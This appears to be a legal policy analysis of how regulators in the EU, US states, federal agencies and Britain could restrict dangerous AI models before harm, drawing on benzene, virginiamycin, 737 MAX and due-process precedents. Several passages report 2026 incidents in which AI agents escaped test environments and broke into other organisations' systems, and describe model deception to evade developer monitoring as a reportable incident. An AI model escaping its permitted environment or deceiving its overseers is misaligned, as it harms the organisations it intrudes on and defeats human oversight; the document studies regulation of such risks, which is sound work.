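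OSHA might have won if it had used the industry's own figures. One industry witness estimated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is roughly one death for every 2,000 workers, much closer to Stevens's one in a thousand than to his one in a billion. But OSHA rejected the estimate and insisted that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. It adopted the 1 part per million limit in 1987, after preparing a quantitative risk assessment. An AI regulator that relied only on a general presumption that powerful models are unsafe could lose for the same reason, unless its statute put the burden of proving safety on developers.

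### Precaution in European law

Under the EU's precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists have fully established it. The leading case concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people. The Council of the European Union withdrew the additive's authorisation in December 1998, and Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, challenged the decision.

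The EU's Tribunal de Primera Instancia, now called the General Court, decided *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* in 2002. According to the United Nations Environment Programme, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including its complaints about the risk assessment and the use of the precautionary principle.

The court set a minimum standard of evidence. *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on the EU case law, explains that authorities do not need conclusive proof that a risk is real or that its effects would be serious. But they cannot take a "purely hypothetical" approach "founded on mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They must first carry out a risk assessment that considers how likely the harm is and how serious it would be.

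The EU's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin did not pose an immediate risk to public health. The court allowed the Council to depart from this advice because the Council had given reasons of comparable scientific weight. This freedom is important for a regulator whose experts disagree, as experts on AI often do. Ferri (2025) concludes from the EU's case law that the precautionary principle could be key to acting early in an emergency, when authorities believe there is a serious risk but lack scientific certainty.

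The European test allows more uncertainty than the Benzene case. A European authority needs scientific support that a risk exists, while Stevens wanted evidence that the risk was probably large enough to matter. The Zero Energy test would probably satisfy the European requirement, since it showed what two existing models could do. A prediction about a model that nobody has trained might not satisfy it, unless there was good evidence about how abilities grow from one model to the next. Economists have criticised precaution for neglecting the benefits lost to a ban, but EU judges also require a measure to be proportionate.

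### Recalling a product before anyone is hurt

US law allows the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to order a recall when a vehicle has a defect that poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety. NHTSA (2016), a non-binding enforcement bulletin, explains how the agency applies this power to automated driving. The agency treats software as vehicle equipment and can act even if no specific safety standard exists for a new technology.

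NHTSA first has to establish a defect. A significant number of failures in normal use is enough, even if their technical cause is unknown. Failures count even when owners contributed to them through neglect or misuse, as long as the misuse was predictable. If engineers know the cause, the agency doesn't need a record of failures. For example, NHTSA considers software defective once the cause of a hazard is known, even if the software has never failed on the road.

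The agency usually has to show that the defect is likely to lead to a "non-negligible" number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. When the hazard is severe enough, a very small number is enough. In a 1977 case about carburettors that could cause engine fires, a federal appeals court accepted that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be unreasonable. The agency may also treat some defects, such as those that cause a sudden loss of control, as safety-related regardless of how many accidents it expects.

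Under a similar rule on predictable misuse, an AI developer could not defend weak safeguards simply by pointing out that its terms of use prohibit hacking. But a recall under this law is not an emergency order, because the regulator must let the manufacturer present evidence and arguments before making a final decision. In practice, manufacturers start most recalls themselves.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

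On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not told most pilots that the system existed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, can issue a binding airworthiness directive when it finds an "unsafe condition" that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It issued one on 7 November, nine days after the crash, warning of "possible impact with terrain". The directive only required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how pilots should respond. The FAA therefore had enough evidence to act by then, but chose a mild measure.

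In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a correction to MCAS, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with more than 2,900 deaths. Over 30 to 45 years, that is about one crash every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft continue to fly while Boeing worked on new software. The House of Representatives' transportation committee described the estimate in its final report on the aircraft in September 2020.

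On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The EU followed on 12 March, calling its decision precautionary. That evening the FAA said it still had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site linked the two accidents. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA engineers had favoured an earlier grounding. One had made a preliminary estimate of a 25% chance of another crash within 60 days, but he lacked detailed flight data and managers had not reviewed his work. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020.

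In December 2018, an official who trusted the estimate of 15 crashes could reasonably have thought there was time for a software fix without grounding the fleet. Much of the predicted danger lay in the future, because the analysts reportedly assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft, and only about a fourteenth of that number were in service. With a fleet that small, the same risk per aircraft implied roughly one crash every 30 to 40 years.

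The weakest assumption was about the pilots. The analysts reportedly assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would handle the failure correctly. But the failure had already occurred on two known flights, and only one crew had recovered, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. That flight was in the same aircraft, the day before the Lion Air crash. If half of all crews failed to recover, the risk would be 50 times higher than the analysts assumed, and the FAA should have expected another crash within seven to ten months. Two flights are far too few to establish a failure rate, and the new instructions may have helped later crews, but the FAA still needed better evidence before it relied on the 99% figure. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the problem in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had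 not told the FAA about this.

A better rule would have required the FAA to ground an aircraft type after a fatal crash if it found that one faulty part could cause the same failure again and the only protection was a pilot response nobody had tested realistically. The FAA could have applied this rule on 7 November, four months before the second crash. Boeing could have ended the grounding by fixing the software or by showing in simulator tests that ordinary crews could handle the failure. The rule would sometimes ground aircraft that crews could have flown safely, but it would not have required an uncertain forecast of crashes or proof that a second accident had the same cause as the first. An AI regulator would face a similar choice if a dangerous model's only safeguards were untested.

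### Acting first and hearing the company afterwards

The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without "due process of law", which normally means the owner can object first. Courts allow exceptions when delay would be dangerous. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city officials wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The warehouse company argued that the city should have to prove its claim first, since the meat could stay in cold storage in the meantime. The Supreme Court ruled for the city. If the officials were wrong, the owner could sue them for damages afterwards, and the officials would then have to prove that the meat had been unfit to eat.

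The modern test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing with live evidence. The Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding what procedure the Constitution requires:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much additional safeguards would reduce it;
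- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost because the decision to stop his payments rested mainly on medical reports, he could respond in writing before the payments stopped, and he could have a full hearing later and recover the money if he won.

For an AI model on a company's own servers, these factors would often favour at least a short hearing before a suspension. The developer could lose a great deal of business, and its engineers might quickly show that a test result was wrong. If the developer planned to publish the weights the next morning, the government would have a much stronger interest in acting before a hearing, because even a two-day delay could make the order useless. The order would then need to be temporary and followed by a prompt hearing.

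In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required federal inspectors to order an immediate stop to surface mining when they found an "imminent danger to the health or safety of the public" or expected significant and imminent environmental harm. Mining companies had objected that they got no hearing beforehand. The Court allowed this because the power applied to emergencies, the law gave inspectors reasonably specific criteria, and companies could get a prompt review. The government had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the mine.

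The statute also defined a danger as imminent if inspectors could reasonably expect it to cause substantial physical harm before the company could correct the problem. An AI law could use the same test, comparing the time until harm with the time needed for a repair.

Congress does not always let a safety regulator shut down a dangerous operation on its own authority. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Benzene case, Congress refused to let the Secretary of Labor shut down plants unilaterally because of an imminent danger. The department has to ask a court for an order. Legislators who distrust an AI regulator could make the same choice, but the regulator would then have to persuade a judge before it could stop an AI system.

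### From the most to the least permissive standard

Regulators in most of these fields can count failures. Vehicle investigators can compare a part's failure rate with that of similar parts, aviation analysts know how many flights an aircraft type has made, and benzene researchers could compare the health of workers with different exposures. AI regulators have few serious incidents to study and often don't know how many people tried to misuse a model.

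NHTSA's alternative of acting on a known technical cause is also difficult for AI, because researchers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did. It works better for weaknesses that testers can reproduce, such as safeguards that a particular method reliably defeats. For other weaknesses, an AI regulator would rely more on a standard like *Ethyl*'s, which allows reasoned judgements from incomplete evidence.

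The order in the table is approximate, and the placement of neighbouring standards is debatable because the laws authorise different measures, from gradual reductions to immediate closure.

| Wording | Proof required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EU precautionary principle | A risk assessment with scientific support, even if the evidence is inconclusive | The withdrawal of virginiamycin from animal feed |
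| "Endangering" health (US water law) | A reasonable medical concern, even if harm is less likely than not | Reserve Mining's duty to stop dumping waste in Lake Superior within a reasonable time |
| "May present an imminent and substantial endangerment" (US waste law) | Evidence of a possible serious threat now, even if injury would come later | An order to deal with chemicals leaking towards a well |
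| "Will endanger" health (US Clean Air Act, 1970 wording) | A significant risk, with a lower probability acceptable for a worse harm | The gradual reduction of lead in petrol |
| "Unreasonable risk" to safety (US vehicle law) | A defect likely to cause a non-negligible number of crashes or injuries, or very few if the hazard is severe | A recall of carburettors that could cause engine fires |
| "Unsafe condition" (US aviation rules) | A finding that the condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design | The change to the 737 MAX flight manual after the first crash |
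| "Reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces (US workplace law) | Evidence that a significant risk more likely than not exists | The benzene limit that the Supreme Court struck down |
| "Imminent danger" (US surface mining law) | A reasonable expectation of substantial harm before the company can fix the problem | An immediate order to stop mining, with a hearing afterwards |
| "Adverse effect" on health (US Clean Air Act, 1970 wording) | Actual harm from the pollutant | The listing of a pollutant for national air quality standards |

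## What regulators may do about AI today, before anyone is hurt

Of the EU, the United States and Britain, only the EU has given a regulator an express power to take a general-purpose AI model off the market because of a risk that has not yet caused harm. The US state laws on frontier models punish developers for failing to plan, disclose and report. US federal regulators have to rely mainly on a consumer protection law that Congress wrote long before such models existed.

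### From an alert to a recall in the EU

The AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission does not have to wait for an injury, because the definition of systemic risk, quoted in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and security that can spread widely.

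A panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may do so when it has "reason to suspect" that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level". According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, at least a simple majority of the panel must agree. Suspicion is a low standard, but a general worry about powerful models would not identify a concrete risk. The Zero Energy result might identify one. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers but doesn't oblige it to.

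With or without an alert, the Commission can demand documents and information from the provider under *Article 91* of the Act. *Article 92* then permits it to evaluate the model if that information is insufficient to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act, or if the AI Office wants "to investigate systemic risks at Union level". The second ground requires no minimum level of evidence. The AI Office must consult a board of national representatives, but it may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

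The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with the general duties of model providers, such as documentation;
- measures to reduce a risk, if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restriction of the model's availability on the market, withdrawal or recall.

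The wording is odd because the most drastic measures have the loosest condition. The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can ask for better safeguards, but a recall only has to be necessary and appropriate. A provider would object that a recall can't require less evidence than a milder measure. No court has had to decide this, but EU judges would probably agree with the provider in an ordinary case, since they insist on proportionality. In an urgent case, the Commission could answer that legislators left out the evaluation requirement for recalls so that it could act quickly.

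A provider must comply with a "request" under Article 93. If it intentionally or negligently fails to do so, Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion. But the Commission must hear the provider before fining it, and a fine does not remove the model from the market. A small developer determined to publish a model's weights could do so long before it was fined.

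Under EU market surveillance rules, which the AI Act extends to model providers, a company normally has at least 10 working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure. The authority may skip this step in urgent cases, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar rule for surface mines in *Hodel*. The Commission can also settle a case by making a provider's own safety commitments legally binding.

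### The gap before release

The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Huijts, a lawyer writing on The Platform Law Blog in September 2026, argued that internal research models and pre-release tests therefore generally fall outside it, even if something goes wrong in a test. He also found little basis for action in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because an internal model is not part of a platform's regulated service.

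The gap matters because the incidents that alarmed the Commission in 2026 happened during tests. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. A Commission official said that the EU would not apply its rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Lawyers dispute this, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

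The Commission has two main arguments from the text. The first is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's network is no longer in a simulation. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which describes a planned field test better than an accidental escape. The second, stronger argument is that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale. Similarly, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*).

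Even if the Commission is right, its theory applies only after an escape has affected the EU market, so it would not clearly allow the Commission to stop a training run when internal tests look dangerous. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission can therefore learn that a model is coming before it can restrict the model's sale.

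### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Under its guidance, the Commission prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public.

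In late August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, later said the questions about safety and security went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, including some in China (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The questions covered outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as legally binding and as a step before formal compliance proceedings.

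On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

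On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The scientific panel, which held its second regular meeting on 23 November, has been involved, but Punto Informatico describes its role in the requests as giving advice rather than issuing a qualified alert.

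About five months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was therefore still collecting information. That pace may be reasonable when an incident has ended and the developer can still withdraw the model. It would be too slow to stop a company that planned to publish a dangerous model's weights within days, and the Commission has not yet shown how quickly it could act in such a case.

### National powers over individual AI systems

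The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product that uses a model, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. The AI Office supervises systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National market surveillance authorities supervise most others.

The European Commission's *Article 79* requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system when the authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the evaluation finds that the system breaks the AI Act's rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't, the authority can provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the rest of the EU. The ban counts as justified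 if no other authority objects within three months, or within 30 days when the system involves a prohibited practice.

Under this article, the authority can start the evaluation because of a risk, but it can order a recall only if it finds a breach. *Article 82*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The authority can require the company to remove the risk, but only if the system is "high-risk", the Act's term for uses in sensitive areas such as medicine or hiring. In 2026 the EU postponed most duties for these systems until December 2027 or later. For now, national authorities have a stronger legal basis to act when a system breaks one of the Act's bans, such as the new ban on tools that generate child sexual abuse material.

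### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

California came close to banning the release of dangerous models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as an attack on critical infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from using such a model internally, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. Before training began, developers would have needed to be able to shut down the model and any copies they controlled.

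The most disputed question was whether the state's attorney general could sue before harm occurred. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to narrow this power and rely more on liability after a disaster. In August, legislators limited the main penalties to violations that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which came to at least $10 million for a model above the cost threshold. The maximum for later violations was 30%.

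The final text did not apply that limit to injunctions, however. It listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" separately, as a remedy for any violation, so the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release of an unreasonably dangerous model without showing that harm was imminent. The amendments removed much of the power to punish a developer before harm occurred but kept the power to seek an injunction. A judge could still have demanded strong evidence before granting one.

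Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" but thought the bill lacked a proper empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then appointed the working group that produced the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

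California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires disclosure but does not ban dangerous releases. Under the text archived by AGORA as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release or to use extensively in-house. Developers must also publish a report on each new model, report certain incidents to the state and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

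The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks these duties, even if nobody has been hurt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Legislators reduced it from $10 million during the final negotiations, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 does not authorise any official to halt a model. In July the committee proposed requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut one down, but the enacted text does not include this duty.

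A developer's own framework could still limit what it may release. If a company promises not to release a model above a certain capability without specific safeguards, breaking that promise violates SB 53. California's general law on unfair competition allows courts to forbid unlawful business practices, including proposed ones, so the attorney general might be able to seek an injunction enforcing the promise. That argument is untested, and a company could weaken it by changing its framework, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Because each developer chooses what triggers its promise, a company with a vague framework would also give the attorney general less to enforce than a careful competitor would.

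### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act initially had a release ban like California's. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban. The final law resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, but the law gives it no power to suspend a model.

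*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS covering developments up to June 2026, describes Illinois SB 315 as recently approved. Unlike the final California and New York laws, SB 315 requires outside evaluation. That could give officials better evidence about a developer's safety practices, though an evaluator's criticism would not by itself stop a release.

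Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act bars the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. Illinois SB 315 probably doesn't either, since CSIS groups it with the other two as a light-touch law, but the enacted text would need to be checked. CSIS also found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. It concludes that the strictest proposals failed while laws close to existing industry practice passed. Such laws can give regulators better information about a model, but an attorney general who learns from it that a release is dangerous still needs another legal basis to stop the release.

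### The Federal Trade Commission and likely harm

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could in some cases act against an AI system before it harms anyone. Under section 5 of the FTC Act, a business practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Section 13(b) allows the FTC to ask a federal court for an injunction when the agency has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

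The FTC would have to argue that releasing a model without adequate safeguards is itself an unfair practice. *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case about hackers who stole payment data from a hotel group's customers, supports part of that argument. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even when criminals directly cause it, and noted that a practice can be unfair before any injury occurs. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would usually have no way to avoid it. The agency would have more trouble showing that the harm outweighs the benefits, because a popular model may be useful to millions of people, so it would do better to challenge a missing safeguard than the whole model.

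In the *LabMD* case, an administrative judge and the FTC's commissioners disagreed about when harm is "likely". File-sharing software on a work computer at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had exposed the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC had no proof that anyone had misused the data. The judge dismissed the case because he found harm possible but not probable. The commissioners reversed his decision in 2016, reasoning partly that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if it is unlikely.

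This reasoning resembles the approach in *Ethyl*, which allowed a lower probability for a worse harm. But the 11th Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, suspended the FTC's order in November 2016 while the appeal continued, saying that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. In its final ruling in 2018, the court left that question open and struck down the order because the FTC had told LabMD to maintain a reasonable security programme without identifying any particular act to stop or perform.

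An FTC case over a frontier AI model could fail because the harm is not "likely" enough or because the order is too vague. A 10% chance of a deadly attack might satisfy the FTC's reading of "likely" but not the 11th Circuit's. An order to "make the model reasonably safe" would probably be too vague. An order to keep a particular model off the market until it resisted a specified method of bypassing its safeguards would be easier to enforce.

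*FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019) limits when the FTC can go to court. The drug company ViroPharma had made repeated filings with regulators and courts, allegedly to delay cheaper competitors to one of its medicines. The filings ended in 2012, and the FTC sued in 2017, when the company no longer owned the drug. The Philadelphia appeals court dismissed the case, holding that section 13(b) requires a violation that is happening or impending, and that past misconduct with a reasonable likelihood of repetition is not enough.

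A developer that has announced a release date for a model with known, serious weaknesses might be "about to violate" the law. One that is still training a model and has no release plan probably isn't, however careless its earlier releases were. The agency's best opportunity would therefore be the short period between the announcement and the release. Even then, it would have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win and that an injunction was in the public interest.

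The FTC has acted once against an AI tool largely because of what users might do with it. In September 2024 it accused Rytr, which runs an AI writing service, of providing a feature that could produce detailed but false customer reviews. The FTC said in its complaint that some users had generated thousands of reviews, but it did not identify any that they had published. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the feature. Two of the five commissioners objected that the agency was punishing a tool with legitimate uses. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, saying that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. Because "unfair" is such a broad word, the FTC's use of its power over unfair practices can change greatly with its leadership.

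The FTC has a stronger case when a company has made a false claim. If a developer falsely tells customers that outside experts tested a model, the agency can treat the claim as deceptive without proving that the model is likely to injure anyone. But an order against the claim might not stop the developer from selling the model. When the federal government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it used export-control law instead of consumer protection law.

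### Britain

Britain still has no statute dedicated to frontier AI. The AI Security Institute can report that a model has compromised Zero Energy, but it has no statutory power to demand access to a model or suspend it. Other authorities would have to show that the danger falls under an existing law.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has one of the more useful emergency powers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it can ask a court for an interim order restricting an online service when the service is probably breaking its duties and the risk of harm is too serious to wait for proof. Those duties concern illegal content and child protection on services such as social networks and search engines, so they would not cover most models whose main danger is their ability to hack. After the Zero Energy test, an official who wanted to suspend GPT-6.2 Astra would have had no power designed for the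 purpose, but could have asked OpenAI to cooperate or looked for grounds for an injunction.

### The powers compared

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Authority and power | Trigger | Stage reached | Use or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: demand information (Article 91) | A need to check compliance | Models on the EU market; the Commission also claims escapes from tests that affect that market | Requests since late August 2026, with further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |
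| European Commission: evaluate a model (Article 92) | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk | As above | Not announced for OpenAI or Anthropic by 4 December |
| European Commission: request risk reduction (Article 93) | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | As above | Not announced for OpenAI or Anthropic by 4 December |
| European Commission: request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Mainly models on the EU market | Not announced for OpenAI or Anthropic by 4 December |
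| EU national authorities: order correction, withdrawal or recall (Article 79) | "Sufficient reason to consider" a risk, then a finding of non-compliance | AI systems on the market or in use | Limited for now, since most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or later |
| EU national authorities: order removal of a risk (Article 82) | A risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act | High-risk systems on the market or in use | Limited for the same reason |
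| California attorney general: seek penalties of up to $1 million (SB 53) | Breach of a planning, disclosure or reporting duty | Release and some internal use | In force since January 2026; no power to halt a model |
| New York attorney general: seek penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million (RAISE Act) | Breach of similar duties | Mainly release, with some duties covering internal use | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; no release ban |
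| Illinois: require outside evaluation (SB 315) | A developer large enough for the law to cover | Depends on the evaluation | Recently approved as of June 2026, according to CSIS |
| FTC: seek an injunction | An unfair or deceptive practice that is happening or "about to" happen | Shortly before release, or later | Order against Rytr in 2024, cancelled in 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute: test models | The developer's agreement | Before or after release | Tests such as Zero Energy; no power to suspend a model |

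## Getting warning signs to the regulator in time

A regulator can stop a model from causing harm only if it learns of the danger in time. In 2026 AI agents repeatedly broke into other organisations' computers during tests and training, and in one case the affected government did not hear about it for twelve weeks. How long such a delay lasts depends partly on who notices the event and partly on what the law requires that person to report.

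### Where the information comes from

Developers hold the logs of what their models did, so most reporting laws place the duty to report on them. In July 2025, only China and the EU had such rules for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 has required reports since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. To verify them, officials need some information that the company did not select.

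Outside assessors could bring warning signs to the regulator. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The organization would send its reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, but the reports could be six months apart. California passed two laws on such assessors in September, but neither requires developers to use one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a state report of 18 November that recommended mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment.

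Assessors also depend on the companies that hire them. A staff member at METR, a non-profit evaluator, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations itself.

Victims can notice a break-in without access to the developer's records, though they often can't tell whose model caused it. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let the public report incidents. Officials must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

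An authority can also look for warning signs itself. The AI Security Institute found one with its Zero Energy test before any incident occurred, but it can test only the models that developers share. The European Commission can demand documents, but it has to know which ones to ask for. California's Office of Emergency Services has less power. The state's SB 53 does not let it order a technical investigation, or even a second report, according to proposed amendments that appear with *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

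### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who go to the attorney general or a federal authority. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

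These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators narrowed the group late in the process, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer on a product team who noticed an agent on another company's network would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, but a company may not break any law by keeping quiet about an incident it has no duty to report. The November report's recommendation to protect contractors and former employees would not help this engineer.

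EU law protects a wider group, including contractors and former workers. Since August 2026, this protection has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports. But here too the protection depends on a suspected breach, so uncertainty about what developers must report also makes it riskier for their staff to speak up.

### What counts as an incident

Under the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, a developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

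- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

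Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed, and it depends on a judgement that a developer can easily dispute. If a foreign government stole a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until someone was hurt.

The FRONTIER Act keeps these four categories but no longer requires weight theft or loss of control to cause death or injury, so the same theft would be reportable at once. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so a developer could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could switch off, even if the agent had already broken into another company. A good definition would cover an agent that leaves its permitted environment, however briefly.

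Both texts apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI expects training to become more efficient, so that smaller runs will soon produce models more capable than today's best. It recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including unfinished ones.

The EU's definition also waits for harm. Under the AI Act, an incident is "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

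- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and later applied it to general-purpose models without adapting it. LawAI notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The definition also fits poorly with the purpose of reporting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers high-risk systems, describes incident reports as an "early warning system", but a report made after the first serious harm can warn only later potential victims.

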